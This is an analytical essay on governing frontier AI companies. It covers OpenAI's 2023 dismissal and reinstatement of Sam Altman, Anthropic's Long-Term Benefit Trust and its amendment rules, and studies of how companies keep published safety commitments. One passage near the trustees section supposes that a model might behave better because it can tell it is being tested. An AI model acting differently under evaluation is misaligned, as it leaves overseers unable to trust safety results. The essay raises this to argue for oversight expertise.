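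On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities. Brockman was not at the meeting. The directors removed him as chairman and asked him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Fan and Nguyen note that, by Brockman's account, she was the only member of management who knew in advance.

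Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He later said he had been willing to accept the decision until others fought back, but by his phone records he was on calls for more than twelve hours a day. By Saturday the press was reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted both men back. On Sunday, November 19, the directors instead replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming service Twitch, and she returned to her old post.

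Altman did not always think he was winning during those days. At one point he asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange became evidence at the 2026 trial and, according to Fortune (2026), inspired many jokes online.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI laboratory. That day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees. They also demanded two new independent lead directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former member of Congress. Murati's name was among the first on the letter, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three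 days earlier, also signed.

The staff had money at stake too. According to press reports at the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Employees at a private company have few chances to sell, and the dismissal put this one in doubt. If the company collapsed, their shares might become worthless. Microsoft's offer made signing the letter much less risky, since those who left had somewhere to go and could expect colleagues to join them. This doesn't prove that they signed for money, and many admired Altman or thought the board had behaved recklessly.

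Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, and Altman and Brockman were back in their jobs the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor became chairman, joined by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Altman and Brockman had to give up their board seats, although Altman later regained his.

### Three explanations

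Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and several of the participants testified under oath. Their accounts need some care because Musk owned a competitor, Altman was a defendant, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified. According to a comment posted with the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever did not know who was paying for his lawyers in an earlier deposition and assumed it was OpenAI.

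Toner says the board dismissed Altman because he withheld information it needed. She told a podcast in 2024 that he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation, and that after years of this the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She said the problems became acute after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She told Fortune (2024) that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. At the trial she described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause.

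Other witnesses supported part of this. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Her evidence carries some weight because she had also signed the letter demanding his return. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman called himself honest, spoke of "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the directors. Musk's lawyers used the earlier testimony to attack Altman's credibility for much of their cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

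The board that replaced Toner's gave a different account. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. The new directors expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. OpenAI did not publish a full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

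Toner and WilmerHale both say that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, but they differ over what that had to do with safety. The WilmerHale summary treats trust and safety as separate subjects, while Toner told SRF that without trust in its chief executive the board could not make sure the company was doing the right thing. Her view is more convincing for a board of this kind, because a part-time director cannot test a model and largely depends on managers for the results.

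A third explanation blames the directors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the firing was "amateur city" and that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. WilmerHale's summary also criticized the board for acting abruptly and for not warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Employees knew Altman, and the board had given them only one unexplained sentence about why it fired him, so they had little reason to side with the board.

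The directors had reasons for secrecy. If Altman was as skilled at managing people as they believed, a warning would have given him time to organize. Explaining more afterwards might have exposed the employees who had complained about him, or invited a lawsuit. But the four apparently expected staff and Microsoft to accept the decision, and they had no plan for a revolt. Sutskever testified that he stood by his role in the dismissal but had not wanted the company destroyed.

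### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, describes the underlying difficulty. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens, which often belongs to whoever has the information.

In their model, a superior with the right to choose among projects can study them personally or rely on a subordinate. Suppose a board learns enough to judge a decision for itself with probability E, and its chief executive does so with probability e. When the board is informed, it decides. When only the chief executive is informed, the board approves his proposal, provided it believes his interests are close enough to its own. The chief executive therefore has real authority over this share of decisions:

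(1 − E) × e

If the board is informed 10 percent of the time and the chief executive 90 percent, he effectively decides 81 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9), although the board has the final word on all of them. If the board were informed 50 percent of the time, his share would fall to 45 percent. Aghion and Tirole also point out that a manager who expects to be overruled more often has less reason to look for good projects, so even a board that cares about the outcome may choose not to monitor him closely.

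This describes OpenAI before November 2023 fairly well. The directors could have stopped ChatGPT, but at least one of them did not know it was coming. The model also shows why distrust made the board's position unworkable. Suppose approving a harmful proposal sets the mission back twice as much as approving a good one advances it. An uninformed board should then approve a proposal only if it thinks the proposal is more than two-thirds likely to be good. Once its confidence in the chief executive falls below that, the board has to investigate everything itself, block whatever it cannot check, or replace him, as the four directors did.

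In the model, an organization carries out the orders of an informed superior, so the model does not explain what happened next. On November 17 the directors had made up their minds and had the votes, and no court overturned their decision. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in people who could leave, and the company depended on Microsoft for money and computers. The board risked destroying the company by insisting on its decision, since the nonprofit could keep legal control and be left with about 30 employees.

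Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This was defensible, since under its Charter OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others to build safe AGI. But destroying the company at that point would have sent most of the staff to Microsoft, a larger company with no nonprofit controlling it. Directors who cared only about safety might reasonably have decided that taking Altman back was less bad. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff therefore weakened the board even if no director cared about money.

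In response to the episode, the campaign group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company now effectively controlled the nonprofit that was supposed to control it. Public Citizen noted in its letter that state law allows the attorney general to seek to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. Dissolution is a drastic remedy, and it could not have helped the directors in a dispute that lasted five days.

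Toner and McCauley came to believe that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice", even with every advantage, as they wrote in 2024 (quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). Toner has since called for companies to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent examiners check whether they do what they claim. Such examiners would raise E, because directors would no longer depend on the chief executive for facts. They would not have stopped staff from leaving in 2023, but a board with independent evidence might have persuaded more of them to stay.

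The episode is good evidence that a board can have all the legal power it needs and still be unable to use it, but much weaker evidence that such power always fails. A rich partner offered to hire everyone, a share sale was pending, the directors explained almost nothing, and they had not prepared the successor's position. Any of these could have been different, and one case can't show which of them decided the outcome. The board's power also had some effect, since Altman had to accept a review of his conduct and a new board on which he had no seat.

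The dismissal also did not test whether staff would obey a board veto over a release, because the four directors never issued one. They removed a popular chief executive, and employees saw a threat to the company's future and to their own savings. An order to hold back one model for three months, with the test results attached, would have required a much smaller sacrifice from them. Many might have accepted it, especially those who had joined OpenAI because of its mission.

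## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from 2023 to mid-2026

Dario Amodei wrote most of the OpenAI Charter while he was OpenAI's vice president for research, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). In 2021 he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 the company gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect a growing share of the company's board, so that investors would not choose every director.

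OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman a few months later. Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. His answer presumably reassured them, but if investors have no reason to fear the Trust, it may have little power.

### What the Trust can do

Anthropic justified the Trust by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people who took no part in it. A customer can demand a lower price for a flawed product, but the general public has no contract with an AI company and cannot charge it for a risk. Anthropic expected AI to create unusually large externalities. It thought that if only stockholders could elect, remove and sue directors, the directors would give too little weight to everyone else.

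The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. In most trusts, trustees manage property for particular beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. The Trust's goal matches the company's, as the lawyers who helped design it explain (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The trustees must therefore see that Anthropic pursues both profit and its mission, so safety is not their only concern.

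The Trust has five seats for trustees, who personally own no stock in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. As trustees, they hold the Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove some of the directors. At first they could choose one of five directors, then two, then three. According to a passage a reader quoted under *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, the last stage was to begin eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or on May 24, 2027, if that came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and the last stage began in November 2024. Holders of common stock and preferred investors elected the other two directors.

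Anthropic said it moved in stages so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also believed that a young company works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as it grows and affects society more.

The Trust's stock does not give it a veto over a model. Anthropic expected the board to keep making the important decisions and did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary business. NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, notes that the trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Anthropic's safety policy, which the company rewrote in 2026, gives the Trust a right of approval in one narrow case, but the company could remove that right by rewriting the policy again.

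If the trustees objected to a release due in ten days, they could only persuade the directors or replace those they had elected. The replacements would want time to read the evidence and would still have to win a board vote, and the model might be released by then. The Trust can more easily influence slower decisions, such as who runs the company and what managers are rewarded for. Anthropic gave the example of the Trust making sure leaders had a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of trying above all to be first to market.

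The trustees have two ways to get information from Anthropic. First, the company must tell them in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. For instance, it must give them five days to respond before it sells or transfers stock carrying half or more of the total votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a trigger of 2 percent, though he admitted he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company. Second, the trustees can request any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, though they have to know what to ask for. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable effort. These rights are broader than those of an ordinary shareholder.

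Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year and are renewable, so a trustee who wants to stay needs the other trustees' support each year. The company cannot impose a candidate, but its managers know the field well, and part-time trustees may find it hard to ignore their advice.

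### The rules for changing it

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation sets out how stockholders can change the Trust's rights. The company and its lawyers gave no percentages when they described the Trust in 2023. Stein-Perlman quoted the rules in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change either in three separate votes, all of which had to pass, or in one vote of all the voting stock. The thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the last stage began.

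| Votes needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | more than 50% | at least 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | more than 50% | at least 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | more than 50% | at least 75% |
| Or a single vote of all voting stock | at least 75% | at least 85% |

Series A is the preferred stock from Anthropic's first large funding round. The Trust's own Class T shares do not count in the single vote. Non-voting preferred stock does not count under either method, so an investor holding only that stock could own a large part of the company and have no say. The percentages apply to all outstanding voting shares, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

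An invented example shows how large a block of votes could stop a change. Suppose the shares that count carry 1,000 votes:

- the founders have 300;
- Series A investors have 100;
- later investors with voting preferred stock have 500;
- employees and other holders of common stock have the remaining 100.

From November 2025, the single vote requires 850 votes to pass, so opponents with 151 votes can defeat it. Under the earlier rule, they would have needed 251. To block a change, however, opponents must defeat it in both the single vote and the separate votes. A later investor with 130 votes holds 26 percent of the later preferred stock and can block the separate votes, which need 75 percent of that group. But the other stockholders have 870 votes and can still pass the change in the single vote. If that investor had 151 votes, the change would fail under both methods. The founders could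 also block it under both methods by voting together.

Supporters of a change need fewer votes if the three groups vote separately. In the example, they need 225 votes from the founders, 50 from Series A and 375 from later investors, a total of 650. Before November 2025 they needed only 151, 51 and 251, a total of 453. Holders of less than half the votes could therefore have changed the Trust, even though Anthropic and its lawyers had described this as a power of a "supermajority" of stockholders. AI Lab Watch said Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these rules, but that it might refer to the separate trust agreement.

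The rules protected the Trust well against outside investors acting alone, because the separate votes always required the founders' support and the single vote required nearly everyone's. They protected it less well if the founders and the large investors agreed. Such agreement would be most likely when a safety measure threatened the value of the whole company, which is also when the Trust would be most needed.

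As a further protection, the certificate requires at least 75 percent of the board to approve the change, which means four directors on a board of five. If the Trust has chosen three of the five, the other two need the votes of two of the Trust's choices. At the end of 2025, the Trust had left seats unfilled and had brought only two new directors onto a board of five, which made the Trust easier to change because the other three directors needed only one of those two votes.

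These rules applied while Anthropic was private. When it listed on the stock market in November 2026, it introduced new classes of shares and a new division of votes.

### The argument that the Trust is powerless

The designers call the stockholders' power to change the Trust without its consent a "failsafe". Anthropic argued that people rarely get such a structure right on the first try, so someone had to be able to repair it. Morley and colleagues add that the failsafe protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. The trustees choose their own successors, so if nobody could amend the Trust, the company could not remove trustees who quarreled or pursued a private cause. Anthropic raised the thresholds over time because it expected to have more experience and more dangerous models later.

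In May 2024, before he had seen the certificate, Stein-Perlman criticized this arrangement in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and Anthropic had not said what percentage of their votes this would take. He thought that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid upsetting stockholders who could remove their powers. He also argued that Anthropic could easily have published the percentage, so not publishing it suggested that it would look bad.

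Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic took credit for a safeguard that nobody outside the company could assess. He did not want the Trust to have as much power as possible, and he accepted that some other group might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately.

The certificate partly resolved this by giving the thresholds and the dates. Stein-Perlman found no major problem in it, though he warned that he was not a lawyer and could have missed a loophole. He expected the 75 percent rule for the board to strongly protect the Trust once the Trust had elected three directors. He also found a clause that seemed to prevent Anthropic from weakening the Trust while the Class T stock existed, but he set it aside because he could not reconcile it with the rules that allow amendments.

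In a later comment on the post, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". His endorsement is limited because he had tried to work out who held the votes and concluded that there was not enough public information. Some shares from the same funding round carried votes and others did not, and he could not tell which investors held voting shares.

Stein-Perlman had not seen the trust agreement, a separate contract that governs the trustees. Morley and colleagues wrote that the agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all use the same process for important amendments. If so, the agreement offers no easier way to weaken the Trust. In 2024 outsiders had to rely on lawyers Anthropic had hired for this information. Another reader wondered whether the Class T shares were subject to a voting agreement that let someone else direct the trustees'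 votes.

The agreement also determines who can sue the trustees. Delaware law allows others to enforce a purpose trust because it has no beneficiaries. According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Stein-Perlman first feared that investors could use the right to undermine the Trust. He later reported that an independent person had told him the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules, but he had not verified this.

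Even if that is correct, only the company and its investors could sue trustees who stopped caring about the public and approved whatever earned the most money, and they might well be content with that. The Trust has more recourse if Anthropic ignores its rights, since as a stockholder it could presumably ask a Delaware court to seat a director it had elected.

Readers of the essay also argued over whether such legal details matter much. One doubted that Amazon and Google would invest billions in a company that might pause its work for months or years, and inferred that they must have more power than the Trust. Others replied that the investors might consider a long pause unlikely, or accept some risk of losing everything for a high expected profit. The replies are convincing, because the investments suggest only that Amazon and Google did not expect the Trust to stop the company. The Trust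 could still have strong legal powers that they expected it never to use.

Another reader suggested that the Trust might exist to free managers from shareholders rather than to restrain them. The reply that PBC status already does this was mistaken, because PBC law only protects directors from lawsuits, while the Trust protects a majority of them from being voted out by shareholders. Even if the Trust never restrains anyone, a cautious chief executive is more secure in the job with a Trust-chosen board than with one that answers to investors. That would be a considerable benefit, but only as long as Anthropic's managers want to be careful.

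### The directors it chose

The Trust filled its board seats well after it gained the right to do so. Vox reported in 2023 that the Trust would elect a director that fall, but the first director the trustees chose, Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024.

| Seats the Trust could fill | Right began | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 2023 | May 2024, with Jay Kreps |
| Two of five | July 2024 | May 2025, with Reed Hastings |
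| A majority | November 2024 | April 2026, with Vas Narasimhan |

Days after Stein-Perlman published his essay, Anthropic announced the election of Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. Some readers suspected a connection, but Stein-Perlman thought the timing was probably a coincidence or a response to questions inside the company. Anthropic mainly cited Kreps's experience building technology companies, which it expected to be useful in its "next phase of growth". Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy left the board at the same time, so it still had only four members.

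Hastings co-founded Netflix and had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. According to Anthropic, Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, cited Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Narasimhan, a physician, runs the drug company Novartis and was the first pharmaceutical executive on Anthropic's board, as Das (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to its board*. He had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

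When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The board had seven members, so a majority required at least four, but the company had publicly credited the Trust with choosing only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, first assumed that the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft who joined in February 2026. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. A comment under Stein-Perlman's 2024 essay had mentioned a plan for the Trust to take over the right to fill her seat.

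If Amodei was the fourth, the majority was less independent than it sounded, because she helps run the company and owns a very large stake in it. The trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, but the company's descriptions of the Trust do not extend that rule to the directors the trustees choose.

Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, about five weeks after Narasimhan joined. By Anthropic's count, that left three Trust appointees among six directors, so they no longer held a majority. The Trust kept its right to elect a majority. Three sympathetic directors could still block anything that needed a majority vote, but they would have to persuade another director to order a delay.

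In an online debate, a defender of the Trust argued that it did not have to fill a seat on the first possible day and could reasonably spend a few months looking for the right person. Another participant pointed out that a board may keep a list of emergency appointees while it waits for a better candidate to resolve a conflict of interest. Both points are fair, but the wait for a majority lasted about 17 months. A Trust that takes this long in ordinary times would need such a list to threaten managers credibly in a dispute over a release.

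### The trustees themselves

Two of the first five trustees had a background in AI safety. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems follow human intentions, and Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The other three came from charities. Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, which works in international development, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US.

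Matheny resigned in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. The Trust did not replace either of them for over a year. In June 2025 it added Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security and has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department.

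Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026, and Bahl and Robinson left at the same time, according to Anthropic (2026). Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models. Ben Bernanke joined on July 9, 2026, Reuters reported. He chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics.

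Bernanke's arrival brought the number of trustees to four, but Kingston later found only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke listed. Investors apparently had not voted to shrink the Trust, a possibility Kingston raised, because the physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a Fortune report. Based on the known dates, the Trust has not had all five trustees since December 2023. If it decides by simple majority, two people could have chosen its directors whenever it had only three trustees.

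### Whether it has changed a safety decision

No public evidence shows that the Trust has changed a safety decision, and its visible acts are appointments. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions, particularly about AI's risks and effects on society, but gives no example of advice that altered a plan. When Bahl and Robinson left, both praised the leadership's commitment to safety, and neither mentioned a disagreement. Anthropic announced the appointments of Narasimhan and Bernanke without saying what the trustees thought of that year's rewrite of the safety policy.

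The Trust may have had influence that outsiders cannot see. An earlier version of the safety policy promised it enough oversight to identify noncompliance, and managers who expect questions may drop a bad plan before anyone writes it down. But there would also be no public evidence of influence if the company had ignored the Trust.

One commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay argued that few boards of any kind are very effective, so outsiders should expect little from this one until they see good evidence. This is a sensible starting point, especially since Anthropic could supply such evidence fairly easily. Each year, it could publish how many times the trustees objected to a safety decision and what the company then did, with confidential details removed. Even one documented case in which an objection delayed a release would be better evidence than another distinguished appointment.

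### Governance experts and AI safety

Critics also complain that the trustees know more about running institutions than about AI safety. After Christiano and Matheny left, Stein-Perlman found it potentially "quite concerning" that the Trust might replace them with people from other fields and put business leaders on the board. In 2026, Kingston thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger that people could lose control of an AI system. The one partial exception he noted was Bernanke, who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

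Anthropic replies that advanced AI will affect health, security and democratic institutions as well as technology, so the Trust needs people who understand those fields. The trustees' main task, selecting directors, also supports this view, because it requires judging people and noticing conflicts of interest, and the trustees can ask the company for technical help. Someone who has run a central bank in a crisis knows that confident experts can be wrong and how much pressure a cautious decision attracts. Companies in Narasimhan's industry must prove to a regulator that a medicine is safe before selling it. He and Liddell now make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

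These are good reasons to have some trustees and directors of this kind, but weaker reasons to have nobody who has studied how AI systems fail. Suppose Anthropic reports that a model showed no dangerous behavior in 500 tests. A former judge would probably ask who ran the tests and whether they had an interest in the result. A safety researcher might ask whether the model behaved better because it could tell it was being tested. If it did, the 500 results would prove little. Trustees who don't think to ask this cannot use their right to information to find out.

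Advisers could fill part of the gap in AI safety expertise. One critic proposed that the Trust hire its own staff, including a safety researcher who reports to the trustees and whom Anthropic cannot dismiss. Staff would also help because the trustees have demanding careers elsewhere and limited time for the Trust. Independent experts are hard to find, because many of the people who know the subject best work for AI companies or for governments that deal with them. Christiano left the Trust for such a government post. Stubbs has scientific training and has written about the difficulty of reproducing research that uses AI, but he is not a specialist in AI safety. His appointment left one seat empty, which the trustees could give to a safety specialist.

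## Published safety policies and how companies kept or changed them

In 2023, AI developers began publishing policies on how they would test and hold back dangerous models, before any law required them to. Such a policy sets a standard before the company knows what it will have to give up to meet it. Outsiders can later compare the company's conduct with the standard, and if it falls short, the company may lose recruits, customers and the trust of officials. Publishing a policy therefore raises both the chance of punishment (p) and the loss (L) in the condition p × L ≥ G.

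A company that publishes a safety policy still makes the decisions itself and usually keeps the right to rewrite the policy. A vague policy is hard to breach, and a company that finds a precise one too burdensome can change it openly and then comply with the new version.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on capabilities and safety. The promises would last until regulation covered the same issues.

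Nobody was responsible for checking the commitments, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that even their scope was uncertain. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company slightly behind its rivals could release a new model that the text didn't cover. The September text compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one.

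Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It went further than the White House commitments because it set out what Anthropic would do in response to test results. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would not deploy it or train it further without stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, that December.

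In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The companies set the levels themselves, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example and traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to these frameworks.

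### Studies of compliance

Wang and colleagues checked how well the 16 companies had kept the White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores. Two of the researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. The whole group settled the rest.

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did best where a promise cost them little. All 16 described what their models could do, which also advertises the product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives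 this average as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits its count of zeros.)

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company broke its word. A company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because many of them had no such products to label. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had changed anything because of the commitments. They recommend that signatories report publicly within about six months on what they did to meet each promise.

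*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about how they build their models, how the models behave and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may reflect new indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But companies in both editions also scored lower, including Anthropic (down 5 points), Google (6), OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37).

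IBM scored 95, so much greater openness is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, concern for reputation mainly keeps companies from ranking near the bottom, and a company can lower its standards with little damage to its reputation as long as another company does worse.

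The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices more broadly. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The overall grades and two of the six categories are most relevant to published policies.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
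| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

These grades depend more on judgment than the other two studies' scores do. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, and several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls.

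The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. They accused the industry of "moving goalposts" and advised Anthropic to reverse its changes. Yet Anthropic kept the overall grade of C+ it had received the previous winter, before it rewrote its policy. The index covers far more than pause pledges, so one change might not move the average, but a company looking only at its rank would have seen no penalty. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was nonetheless affecting discussions inside the companies, more than half of which had now taken part.

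### Late and missing system cards

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A promise to publish one is among the easiest to check, because readers can usually see whether a release includes it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card. The company told the technology site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when it made the model generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the public began using the model.

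OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025. It published the tool's system card on February 25, when it opened the tool to more subscribers. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate one.

OpenAI's explanation has some merit, because a model weaker than those already on sale may add little danger, and repeating every test for every release would take staff away from riskier systems. Google's explanation is weaker, since people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro whatever Google called the release, and a safety report that arrives three weeks later cannot help anyone object beforehand. Each company decided whether its promise applied by choosing a label for its model. Journalists noticed the missing reports within days, but the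 companies received little punishment beyond bad press.

### Anthropic's pledge before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May of that year, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It set capability thresholds, which were levels of ability that required stronger safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 safeguards, which protected against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers.

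Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless tests showed it was safely below. If the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. The company expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

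Anthropic's pledge had gaps. The company had not yet specified the safeguards for its higher thresholds, though it promised to do so before training or deploying a model that reached them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough and only had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without comparable protection.

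Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times. In October 2024, it reported that it had technically broken its own rules in a few places, for example by finishing a round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that rushing had made the tests worse. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic disclosed each change and gave reasons. Its report of a three-day delay suggests that it was not trying to hide its lapses, but outsiders learned of the delay only because Anthropic told them.

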